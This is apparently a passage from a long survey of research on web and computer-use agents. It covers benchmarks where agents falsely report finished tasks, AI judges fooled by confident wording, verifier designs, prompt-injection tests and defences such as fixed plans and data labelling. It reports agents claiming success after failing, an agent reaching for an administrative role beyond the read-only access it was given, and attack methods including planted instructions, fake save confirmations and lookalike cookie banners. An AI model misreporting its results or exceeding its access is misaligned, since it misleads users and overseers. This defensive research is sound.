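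The best evidence that stronger models cope well comes from the REBASE experiment, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 97.5% of tasks on the updated Android apps without any recordings. The updates were real, but each was the next release that changed a screen the agent used, so the changes were probably much smaller than TimeWarp's.

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much larger problems when they disrupted ten purpose-built websites. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured how many checkpoints each agent passed.

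| Condition | Average of eight models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal website | 54.3% | 55.0% | 55.5% |
| Elements moved, rotated or resized | 45.8% | 41.6% | 49.1% |
| Some clicks need a double-click, and the page explains this | 31.3% | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| Some clicks need a double-click, without explanation | 26.2% | 28.9% | 23.4% |

People passed every checkpoint in all conditions. Changed controls caused the agents more trouble than a distorted layout did, and many agents kept repeating actions that had no effect. Few real websites would start requiring double-clicks, so the last two rows show how badly agents handle a broken convention rather than how a typical redesign would affect them. The agents also averaged between 49 and 80 steps on the normal websites, where people needed seven, so some of the failures may reflect poor general performance. Newer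 models may do better both in general and with unfamiliar controls.

These success rates don't show how many failures the user would notice. Some agents couldn't find the search box on the oldest version of the encyclopedia site and clicked around without making progress. In another case, an agent asked to count the articles about Morocco published in 2009 correctly wrote in its notes that there was one, then told the user there were two. TimeWarp scores both failures as zero, but only the wrong count looks like a finished task.

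Bai and colleagues compared what agents reported with what they had achieved. The agents overstated their success even on the normal websites, and the gap grew when the controls changed. In the worst case, an agent claimed to have completed 5.3 times as many tasks as it had.

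## Agents that report success after failing: the BreakingWeb experiments

When an agent falsely reports that it has completed a task, its user has no reason to check, whereas a user whose agent gives up knows the job still needs doing. TimeWarp's scores don't separate these two kinds of failure. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how common false completions are by comparing what agents declared with what the websites had stored.

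The BreakingWeb benchmark, released in September 2026, has 519 tasks. Agents attempt each one twice, once on a normal website and once on a copy with a problem that a competent user could work around. The problems lowered the pass rates of six agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points. In 75% of the failures that the researchers classified, the agent had declared the run finished although a required change was missing.

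### How BreakingWeb tests an agent

Yin and colleagues built working imitations of Gmail, Amazon, Reddit, Booking, the share-trading app Robinhood, a patient portal and a course website. They introduced problems at four points:

- **Content:** the site contains a phishing email, or a product almost identical to the right one.
- **Stored data:** timestamps are out of order, or a label the agent needs is missing.
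- **Network traffic:** the server returns a temporary error, out-of-date information or a false confirmation.
- **The page:** a button ignores a click, or a label sits beside the wrong box.

About 40% of the altered websites combine two or three of these alterations. Both runs use the same instruction, starting data and definition of success.

After each run, software compares the website's stored data with the data from before the run and calculates:

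score = (Σ wₚρₚ / Σ wₚ) − Σ λₙ

- p stands for each change the task requires, wₚ is its weight, and ρₚ is the fraction of it that the agent completed.
- n stands for each rule the agent broke about data it should have left alone, and λₙ is the penalty.

The software keeps the score between 0 and 1, and an agent passes only if it scores 1 with no penalty. The agent's report doesn't affect the score. Suppose the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read. An agent that marks only four scores 0.8 and fails, and so does one that marks all five but also changes an unrelated message.

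### What the agents declared

The six main agents read pages as text, through the same open-source framework that Hossen used.

| Model | Passed on normal websites | Passed on altered websites | Of runs declared finished on altered websites, share that had failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
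| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |

The Gemini and GPT agents reported finishing 99% to 100% of their runs on altered websites, so their reports gave almost no information about which runs had succeeded. The two Claude agents reported finishing only about 65% of theirs, but those reports were wrong about as often as the other agents' reports.

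Besides false completions, the last column includes runs in which the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone. Without those runs, the figures range from about 40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to just over 70% for GPT-5.4 mini.

The 75% figure excludes 250 of the six agents' failed runs, which the researchers did not classify. Most of those runs ended without a declaration. If all 250 are counted as failures of another kind, false completions made up 66% of all failures.

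Allowing more actions would not have fixed much. The limit of 40 actions stopped fewer than 1% of runs, and when Yin and colleagues raised the limit for 36 Opus 4.7 runs that had reached it and failed, 28 failed again. Reminding the agents to check their work was not enough either, because the framework's instructions already included verifying that the task was complete before reporting.

Three of the models also attempted the tasks using only screenshots. They passed far fewer tasks, between 10% and 34% even on normal websites, but their failures were often easier to spot. In 57% of the failures the researchers classified, the agent never declared the run finished, usually because it kept repeating an action that had no effect.

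### A save that never happened

Suppose the woman with the electricity bill moves house and asks her agent to update her address on the electricity company's website. The agent types the new address and clicks "Save", and the page displays "Saved". But the server has stored nothing, so her next bill goes to the old address.

BreakingWeb creates this fault by intercepting the agent's request before it reaches the part of the server that stores data. It then sends back the response a successful save would have produced, and the page may also display its usual confirmation. After a set number of these false confirmations, saving works normally, so an agent that notices the problem can try again.

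Of the 504 runs that included such a fault, 354 failed (70%). The failure rate ranged from 62% to 94% depending on the model. In one failed run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to the imitation Amazon, received a false confirmation, and declared the task finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. It had completed the same return on the normal website.

When a false confirmation was the only problem in a task, pass rates fell by 51.5 points, compared with 4.8 points when the only problem was a set of lookalike items. The two groups contained different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison is still better evidence that false confirmations are unusually hard than the 70% figure, because agents also failed 67% of the runs with other problems. In a separate test, the researchers raised the number of false confirmations from zero to three on the same tasks,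 and all three agents tested did worse with each increase.

The agent could catch the fault by reading the stored address again:

1. The agent clicks "Save" and sees the confirmation.
2. It leaves the form and opens the account page afresh, so that the website has to fetch the stored address.
3. It compares that address with the one the user gave.
4. If the old address is still there, it saves again and repeats the check.

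Pre-execution validation can't catch this fault, because it checks the page before a click and the fault occurs afterwards. Yin and colleagues recommend re-reading, but did not test agents that had to do it.

The check also has to cover the right details. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines success as a condition on the stored record after the action. For the woman's electricity payment, such a condition might be:

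C = [payment exists] ∧ [payee = electricity company] ∧ [amount = amount due]

The symbol ∧ means "and", so C is true only if all three parts are true. An agent that looked only for a new payment would accept one that went to the wrong company. Such shallow checks are common. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, between 40.9% and 58.0% of false completions involved a file, record or setting that existed but had the wrong contents. The agents had often checked only that the item existed.

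Re-reading too early can cause a different error. A bank may take a minute to list a new payment, and an agent that looks after five seconds might conclude that the payment failed and send it again. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) describes software that accepts a completion report only after checking the stored state. If the check does not succeed within the time limit, the task ends as "unverified". For a payment, "unverified" would be a better message than "paid" or "failed" because it would prompt the user to check her account before anyone pays again.

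### How people did

People attempted 140 of the tasks. The problems lowered their pass rate by 10.0 points on the first attempt, from 76.4% to 66.4%. Each person then immediately repeated the task on a reset website, and on these second attempts the drop was 5.7 points, from 80.7% to 75.0%. The agents' pass rates fell by 17.9 to 27.6 points.

The first attempt is the fairer comparison because the agents had no practice run to learn from. The comparison is still approximate, since the agents' figures cover all 519 tasks. Only four people recorded the main results, and they were research collaborators rather than ordinary users. Individual differences were large: when a second person repeated 35 of the tests, the two people agreed only 68.6% of the time on whether the task could be completed.

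People also failed almost a quarter of the tasks on normal websites at the first attempt, which suggests that the tasks were demanding or the scoring strict. But a problem on the website usually meant a little extra effort for them rather than failure. The median first attempt took 82.0 seconds on an altered website and 75.7 on a normal one.

### Declared and confirmed success in WebPageBench

BreakingWeb's figures come from websites where something had gone wrong, but *WebPageBench* measured the gap between declared and confirmed success on websites that worked properly. Its six mock websites, all in Russian, record an event whenever a visitor takes a meaningful action, such as choosing a city or adding an item to the basket. Each task lists the events that must appear in the log. To buy a train ticket, an agent has to choose the right departure city, destination, date, train and fare, add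 the ticket to the basket, and pay. If it gets only the fare wrong, it meets six of the seven conditions but still fails the task.

An event log records steps that the final data might not, such as whether the agent ever opened a particular document. But the pages themselves send the events, so if a server lost a save after the page had logged it, the log could show a success that BreakingWeb's check of stored data would reject.

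The largest gap between the tasks an agent declared finished and those it completed was 41 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in a framework called OpenManus, declared all 152 tasks finished but completed 59% of them, according to the log. In another framework, OpenHands, the same model declared 64% finished and completed 63%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenHands declared fewer tasks finished (46%) than it completed (57%), because 18 of its 87 successes ended without a declaration.

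Each combination ran only once, so small differences mean little. But a gap that changes this much with the framework can't come from the model alone. A company that switches frameworks would need to measure again how reliable its agent's reports are.

WebPageBench could eventually show which parts of a page cause false completions. Of its 152 tasks, 87 are copies of other tasks with a changed interface, and 82 of those copies change only one setting. In one pair, the agent picks a date from a pop-up calendar in the original and types it into a box in the copy. The published results don't yet separate the originals from the copies, so they can't show whether a particular control makes a difference.

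### Why AI judges believe false completions

A company could have another AI model read the record of each run and judge whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) found that such judges are poor at spotting false completions. The study used existing runs from two benchmarks in which agents mostly call software tools instead of operating web pages.

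In tau2-bench, agents act as customer service staff for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Advani examined 9,876 conversations with eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures they told the customer they had done something they had not, such as issuing a refund. That is 36% of the failures and about 6% of all conversations. False completion was much rarer than on BreakingWeb's altered websites, mainly because the agents failed less often.

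False completions made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently. This may have discouraged or exposed false reports, but Advani cautions that the tasks also differed in other ways.

In AppWorld, agents use personal apps for jobs such as payments and shopping, then record whether they succeeded. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. The figure applies to older models such as GPT-4o, and to two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure. Advani excluded runs in which the agent recorded no result.

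Models that reason at length did not necessarily report outcomes more accurately. In tau2-bench, Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely reported completion in 79% of its failures, the highest rate, while GPT-5.2 had the lowest at 13%. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to explain why an action should have worked, though it could have checked the result.

Advani tested five AI judges on tau2-bench with several sets of instructions and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false completion as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given a full description of what the task required.

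The judges treated a confident ending as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs that closed with phrases such as "successfully" or "your refund has been processed" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whether or not the agent had succeeded. When Advani compared false completions only with honest failures, the judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which is worse than guessing, because they tended to rate the false completions as more successful.

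Removing the closing message didn't solve the problem. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved from 0.58 to 0.64. In AppWorld, where the agents wrote no closing message, judges gave weight to long sequences of actions instead, and the best score was 0.54. Some of those agents had only read data. When Advani told the judges that reading alone can't complete a task that requires a change, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.39 to 0.54, but the other two judges' scores fell.

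Advani got better results from a much simpler program trained to recognise the words that tend to appear in false completions. It scored 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that were not in its training data. If a company reviewed the 10% of runs that the program ranked as most suspicious, it would catch 72% of the false completions, compared with 13% for the best AI judge. But half of the flagged runs would be false alarms, and the score dropped to about 0.7 when a program trained on airline conversations was tested on shop conversations, or the reverse. A program that relies on wording is also easy to mislead, since an agent can describe the same failure in different words.

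### Noticing a mistake without fixing it

In September 2026, Rahman, Kim and colleagues reported in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that computer-use agents usually notice their mistakes. This seems to contradict the results above, because if agents usually notice their mistakes, it is surprising that they so often report success after failing.

Part of the explanation is that these agents typed commands into a terminal, which prints an error message when a command fails. Across all task types in the study, agents usually noticed a mistake only after such a message. They caught mistakes in only about one run in seven when nothing was visibly broken, which is also the situation after a false "Saved" message.

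Agents that notice a mistake also don't always fix it. After a first mistake, the computer-use agents solved the task only 19% of the time. By contrast, agents working on software overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because automated tests, which have few equivalents on websites, exposed the faults and later confirmed the repairs.

In one BreakingWeb run, an agent noticed a problem but still falsely reported success. The user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to sell all the shares in her worst investment and use the proceeds to buy shares in her best one. The first order produced an error, so the agent switched to a different order form. Later orders returned a false "pending" status. After 22 steps, the agent declared that both orders had gone through, although no shares had changed hands. It had responded sensibly to the error but never checked whether its workaround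 had succeeded.

Some agents do check their work, but the tests they devise are too weak. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs by an agent using the Kimi K3 model on terminal tasks. In 35 of them, the agent's final report said it had verified every requirement. The agent had no access to the official test, so it devised its own, which its work passed.

In other cases, the agent has the evidence and misjudges it. In *RUIBench* (2026), coding agents controlled robots, and Claude Code claimed success at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts. A separate AI judge, shown only the last images Claude Code had received, recognised 70.2% of these claims as false. The judge had the advantage of looking at the result afresh, since it hadn't done the work itself.

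### Making the agent check before it reports

If agents don't reliably check their own work, the software around them can reject a completion report until they have checked. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, tested this with four models that wrote code to design mechanical parts, such as brackets and bushings. The task suits the experiment because software can measure the finished part exactly.

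They counted a silent failure when the agent produced a valid part and said it was done, but the part missed at least one requirement. Each arrangement had 156 attempts:

| Arrangement | Silent failures | Share of "done" claims that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent writes the design once, with no measurements | 22 (14.1%) | 64% |
| Agent gets measurements but may say "done" before seeing those of its final design | 14 (9.0%) | 68% |
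| Agent must see measurements of its final design before saying "done" | 5 (3.2%) | 96% |

The fall from 14.1% to 3.2% therefore combines the effects of the measurements and the rule. The fairest test of the rule compares the last two rows, where the agents received the same kind of feedback. Silent failures fell from 14 to 5, a difference that would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the rule had no effect. The improvement in the accuracy of "done" claims was too large to be chance. However, two of the models were tested without the rule three months after they were tested with it, which may have affected the results.

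The software never told the agents whether a part was correct, so they had to compare the measurements with the specification themselves, and this sometimes failed. One agent designed a bushing with a hole that stopped halfway through. It saw the measurement, wrote that the hole was half the required length, and still reported that the task was done.

The study has only 13 tasks. One had an ambiguous specification that accounted for many of the silent failures, but with that task excluded, silent failures still fell from 16 to 2. Enforced checking also used about 13 times as much input text and twice as much output, because the agent went through several rounds of measurement and correction.

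For a browser agent, a similar rule would reject a completion report unless the agent had reopened the relevant page after making its last change. It would have made Gemini check the order's status before reporting the return. But checking is less reliable on the web than in design software. A page may show out-of-date information, and some actions, such as sending a message through a contact form, leave no page on which to check the result. Rodrigues and colleagues did not test browser agents, so it is unknown how much the rule would help them.

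### Independent verifiers

A separate verifier can check a run after the agent has finished. In April 2026, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, introduced the Universal Verifier, which was the work of Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase. It works as follows:

1. An AI model writes a list of criteria from the user's request, before it sees what the agent did.
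2. The software rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and selects the most relevant ones.
3. The model scores the criteria. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence.
4. The model looks for side effects the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the basket, then decides whether the user got what she wanted.

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier's verdicts with human judgements on two sets of runs, 140 labelled by their own annotators and 106 by Browserbase's. They also tested the judges from two older projects, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with their original models and with GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses. Each cell gives the result for the set of 140, then the set of 106.

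| Verifier | Failed runs it accepted | Successful runs it rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager, original model | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge, original model | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

The Universal Verifier accepted far fewer failed runs than the older judges did with their original models. Its better model explains part of the difference, especially on the set of 140, but its design also helped. When the older judges used the same model, they either accepted more failures or rejected many more successes.

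These results are much better than those of Advani's judges, which read written records of what the agents said and did. Screenshots give a judge evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's wording, and fixed criteria specify what to look for. The two studies used different tasks, though, so comparing them doesn't show how much each feature matters.

After reading the verifier's explanations, Browserbase's annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure because they had missed something. A user who glances at a finished task would probably miss more than a paid annotator does.

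The verifier's main drawback is that it rejects almost a third of real successes. If an agent attempted 100 tasks and completed 60, then at the rates for the set of 106, the verifier would accept about 3 of the 40 failures but reject about 19 of the 60 successes. An agent that automatically repeated every rejected task could book the same hotel room or pay the same bill twice, so it should first check whether the original attempt had worked.

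The Universal Verifier also has access only to what appeared on the screen. If the electricity company's page displays "Saved" but the site keeps the old address, and the agent stops there, the screenshots support the agent's false report. The verifier could catch the error only if the agent had reopened the account page and a screenshot showed the old address.

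## Limiting what a misled agent can do: plans fixed in advance and tracked data

A verifier that checks a task only after it is finished cannot stop a payment to a thief. Developers can act earlier by training the model to ignore planted instructions and by restricting what the agent can do if it follows them anyway. Training has made great progress, and in a July 2026 test, no attack succeeded against three Claude models running with automated review. But attackers still succeed in other tests, and two research designs from 2026 limit the damage when they do. One commits the agent to a plan before any model looks at the screen. The other tracks where each piece of text came from and restricts where it may go.

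### How well models resist planted instructions

Anthropic says any web page an agent visits could be a route for an attack. Developers therefore train models to put the user's request above anything written on a page. They also add filters that scan incoming text. Claude Code, for example, has a filter that checks web pages, files and the output of other programs, and warns the model if something looks like a prompt injection.

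Anthropic commissioned the July test from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Each contained planted text meant to make the agent do something irreversible, such as sending private data to an attacker. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times per model, with and without the automated review that each company offers.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without review | With review |
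| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost all the attacks without review, so the test provides little evidence about what review adds for them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, review cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds.

Anthropic paid for the test and used it to promote auto mode. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not revise them for the models in the table. A real attacker could keep revising them, and when Wang and colleagues revised their attacks against BrowserOS, leaks became much more common. The test also used only 72 scenarios. If attacks worked in one in 25 scenarios of this kind, a test of that size would still find no successful attacks about 5% of the time.

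Trajectory Labs connected Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents to the browser with its own simple software, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of its automated review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 were similarly encouraging, and its system card lists resistance to injection in coding, computer use and browser use among the model's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 were more mixed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that the model rarely failed against attacks made directly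 in the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content, which is how they reach a browser agent.

Attacks still worked on the models of November 2026. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adds attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's models had improved a great deal from GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 33.3%, but Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5.

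PromptArmor, a security company, set out to build attacks that work on the strongest models. It did not test browser agents, but its results are a reason to read other resistance figures with caution, because such figures depend heavily on who wrote the attacks. Opus 5 resisted every attack in the Trajectory Labs test with auto mode on, but a tenth of PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against it.

OpenAI says it wants people to trust its agent like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Even a careful colleague can be deceived, so companies also limit what one employee can do alone.

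### A plan written before the agent sees the screen

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) divide the agent's work between two models. A planner decides what to do but never sees the screen. A screen reader sees the screen but can't decide what to do. The programmer Simon Willison described this separation in 2023, and a system called CaMeL applied it to agents that use tools with fixed functions, such as "send email". The version for computer use works as follows:

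1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program. It includes branches for whatever the agent might find, such as a sign-in page or a cookie banner.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When a step depends on the screen, the software asks the screen reader for a description or for the position of a button.
3. Another model call compares the description with what the plan expected, and returns only true or false.
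4. The software follows the matching branch and carries out the action written there.

Suppose the woman with the electricity bill asks this agent to pay it. The planner writes a program that reads the amount due on the electricity company's website, opens her bank's site, chooses the company from her saved payees and enters the amount. A thief has planted text on one of the pages that asks for a payment to a new account. The text may mislead the screen reader, but the program has no step for adding a payee, and nothing the screen reader returns can create one. This property, called control flow integrity, means that the planner alone determines which actions can happen and in what order. It holds regardless of how persuasive the text is or how the model was trained.

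The planner has to cover the screens that might appear without observing any of them, which makes its programs long. CaMeL's plans for agents with fixed tools averaged 52 lines and four branches, while the plans for computer use averaged 213 lines and 40 branches. About half of a computer-use plan went unused on any one run.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop work. They ran three ordinary agents, then gave each agent's protected version the tasks that the ordinary version had solved.

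| Agent | Tasks the ordinary agent solved | Protected agent, one attempt | Protected agent, within five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |

According to the paper's summary, the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. Researchers running a benchmark can reset the computer between attempts and pick out the successful one afterwards, but an agent can't safely try five times to pay a bill. Foerster and colleagues also compared the protected version with a weakened baseline. They limited the ordinary Claude agent to 15 steps per task, and it scored 37.7%, compared with a published result of 58.1%.

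The table leaves out tasks that the ordinary agent failed, so in that respect it understates what the design can do. Across the 339 OSWorld tasks that software can score, the protected UI-TARS agent solved 51 on one attempt, compared with the ordinary agent's 60. With three attempts, it solved 77. The paper's claim of a 19% improvement for small models relies on those three attempts.

The quality of the planner mattered most. On the 60 tasks in the last row, changing the screen reader made almost no difference, and the agent solved 39, 40 or 41 within five attempts. GPT-5 was the best of nine planners compared on 17 tasks, solving 12. Much stronger models are now available, so the same design might reduce an agent's ability less today.

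The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the ordinary one. Foerster and colleagues also tried a version that plans one step at a time while software hides the screen's content from the planner. It solved about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because the planner had to reread the whole history at every step.

### When the screen reader is deceived

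A web page can't add a step to the plan, but it can affect what the screen reader reports, and the plan relies on those reports. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, most browsing plans include a routine for closing cookie banners. If an advert resembles one, the screen reader may report the advert's position, and the click takes the agent to a site the attacker chose. Every action is in the plan, and the advert needs no hidden instructions because it deceives the model much as a misleading advert deceives a person.

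Foerster and colleagues compared the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and asked independent models to confirm the result, but some deceptive elements passed both checks. Stricter checks covered more kinds of attack but rejected legitimate parts of pages.

The fixed plan still limits the damage. An attacker can fairly easily cause one wrong click in a common routine, but redirecting a bank transfer could require predicting the plan and falsifying several reports. The risk is greater if the plan takes an important value from the screen. If the woman's plan had read the payee's account number from a web page, anyone who controlled that part of the page could have chosen where the money went.

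The original CaMeL can restrict where such values go, for instance by controlling who may receive an email. Foerster and colleagues left out these rules, which are hard to apply to a computer-use agent because a click might follow a link or confirm a payment, depending on what is under the pointer.

### How SPIDES labels and tracks text

SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, applies rules of this kind to clicking and typing in a browser. Each piece of text on a page has two labels:

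- **Integrity** is "trusted" if the website's operator vouches for the text, and "untrusted" if it comes from someone else, as a product review does.
- **Readers** lists who may receive the text: the user, particular websites, or everyone.

Website operators write these labels into their pages. The user keeps a list of operators she trusts to do this, and text from any other site counts as untrusted and public.

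The agent's main model first sees a placeholder instead of any untrusted or private text. It can copy the placeholder into a form without reading the text, have a separate model with no tools process the text, or reveal the text to itself. If it reveals untrusted text, SPIDES treats all its later decisions as possibly influenced by an attacker. Its output after revealing private text can go only to recipients allowed to receive that text.

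Before each action, the software checks two conditions. The trust condition holds if neither the model's context nor the text it is about to use contains anything untrusted. The reader condition is:

o ∈ R_context ∩ R_text

- o is the website that would receive the text.
- R_context is the set of readers allowed to receive everything the model has revealed so far.
- R_text is the set of readers allowed to receive the text in this action.

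The symbol ∩ means that a reader must be in both sets. The rules then depend on the action:

- Clicking, opening an address or submitting a form on a trusted site requires the trust condition, because the action might use the user's account.
- Filling in a form without submitting it, or doing any of these things on another site, requires either condition.
- The agent may always read pages and may never run its own code.

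If an action breaks the rules, the software asks the user to approve it.

Suppose the woman asks her agent to sort her mailbox at mail.example, and one message comes from a thief. Her messages are labeled "untrusted", and their only permitted readers are the woman and mail.example. The agent reveals the thief's message, which misleads it into trying to copy her other messages into a form on forum.example. The trust condition fails because the thief's text is in the model's context. The reader condition fails because forum.example is not a permitted reader. The software stops the agent before it types anything and asks the woman.

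The table compares this with three other actions.

| Action | Trust condition | Reader condition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type the messages into a form on forum.example | Fails | Fails | Asks the user |
| Type them into a draft reply on mail.example | Fails | Holds | Goes ahead |
| Press "Send" on that reply | Fails | Holds | Asks the user |
| In a new task, copy the amount due from the electricity company's site into the bank's form and press "Pay" | Holds | Fails | Goes ahead |

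SOPGuard, the defence tested on SOPBench, would have interrupted the last action because the two sites have different origins. SPIDES allows it because both operators are on the woman's list and no text from outsiders was involved. If the agent had taken the amount from an email, SPIDES would also have prompted her.

The last row also shows that SPIDES lets private data go anywhere when nothing untrusted is involved. It therefore doesn't stop an agent from mistakenly entering the woman's bank balance into the wrong website's form.

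### What SPIDES achieved and what it needs

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a set of 28 imitation websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Twenty-two of the ordinary tasks required moving information between origins. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed, averaged over five rounds.

| Model | No defence | SPIDES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
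| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES than without it. Its provider's safety filters blocked some tasks involving passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding that text from the main model. For the other models, SPIDES reduced the share of tasks completed by between almost nothing and 11 percentage points. Running a task with SPIDES cost between $0.37 and $1.42, about twice as much as without a defence.

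No attack succeeded, even when the researchers let the attacker choose the output of a model that had read planted instructions. But they assumed an ideal user who refuses every unsafe request and approves every legitimate one. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. Real users are less careful, as Anthropic's experiment showed, so some attacks would probably get through.

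A defence called UCM works without asking the user for approval. It hides untrusted text from the main model, but a separate model can read that text and pass back short values, such as a number. UCM blocked every planted instruction, but between 43.3% and 63.3% of the attacks that supplied false data succeeded, depending on the model. Foerster and colleagues' screen reader has the same weakness. Zverev and colleagues extended UCM to hide these values from the main model too. The extended version stopped every attack without asking the user, but completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with all five models. It might suit someone who would approve every prompt without reading it.

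The main obstacle to using SPIDES is that website operators have to label their pages. The authority envelope gate also needs websites to cooperate, but a missing label is harder to notice than a missing gate. On a site the user has listed as trusted, SPIDES treats unlabelled text as trusted and public. If the woman lists a shop that has never labelled its reviews, SPIDES treats every review as the shop's own words. If she leaves the shop off her list, SPIDES treats her order history there as public. The researchers labelled MicroNet's pages themselves, so their results don't show how well SPIDES would work with missing or mistaken labels.

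SPIDES also works only with agents that read pages as text. An agent that works from screenshots would need another way to connect each label to a part of the image.

### Limits in shipped products

Vendors mostly use simpler restrictions that don't need the websites' help. Suppose the woman asks her agent to compare electricity tariffs, and an attacker has planted text on one page to send the agent to her bank's website. Each measure in the table would interrupt the attack at a different point.

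| Measure | Example | Effect on the attack | When it doesn't help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate browser profile | Built-in browser of the ChatGPT desktop app | The agent reaches the bank's sign-in page | She has signed in to her bank there |
| Signed-out mode | ChatGPT Atlas, until it closed | The agent has no access to her account | Her task requires an account |
| Limits on sites for a task | Google's design for auto browse in Chrome | The agent can't act on the bank's site | Her task involves the bank |
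| Second model that checks actions | Auto mode in Claude Code, Auto-review in Codex | The reviewer may notice that a transfer isn't part of the task | The reviewer makes a mistake |

A separate profile and a signed-out mode give the most dependable protection because they take away the agent's access to the user's accounts instead of judging how it uses that access. A separate profile protects less as the user signs in to more accounts there.

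Limiting which sites an agent can use is more flexible than fixing its plan in advance. In Google's design, the component that sets the limits never receives web content, like CaMeL's planner, but it lets the agent choose the individual steps. However, if the woman asks the agent to pay a bill, her bank is on the list of allowed sites, and the limit doesn't stop a payment to the wrong account.

A second model can judge the agent's actions, so it may also catch mistakes that involve no attacker. In one case Anthropic describes, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The reviewer in auto mode blocked the attempt.

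But the reviewer is also a model and can be wrong. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the results to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses, so the reviewer would probably miss a smaller share in ordinary use.

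### Fixed plans on changing websites

Fixing a plan in advance makes a browser agent less able to adapt to unexpected pages. If a bank moves or renames its "Pay" button, the screen reader can still find it, because it looks for the button while the program is running. If the bank adds a second confirmation screen, the plan needs a branch for that screen, which a good planner may have written because many banks ask for confirmation. If the bank asks customers to choose between two new kinds of payment, the plan may contain no suitable step, even though an ordinary agent could read the explanation and choose.

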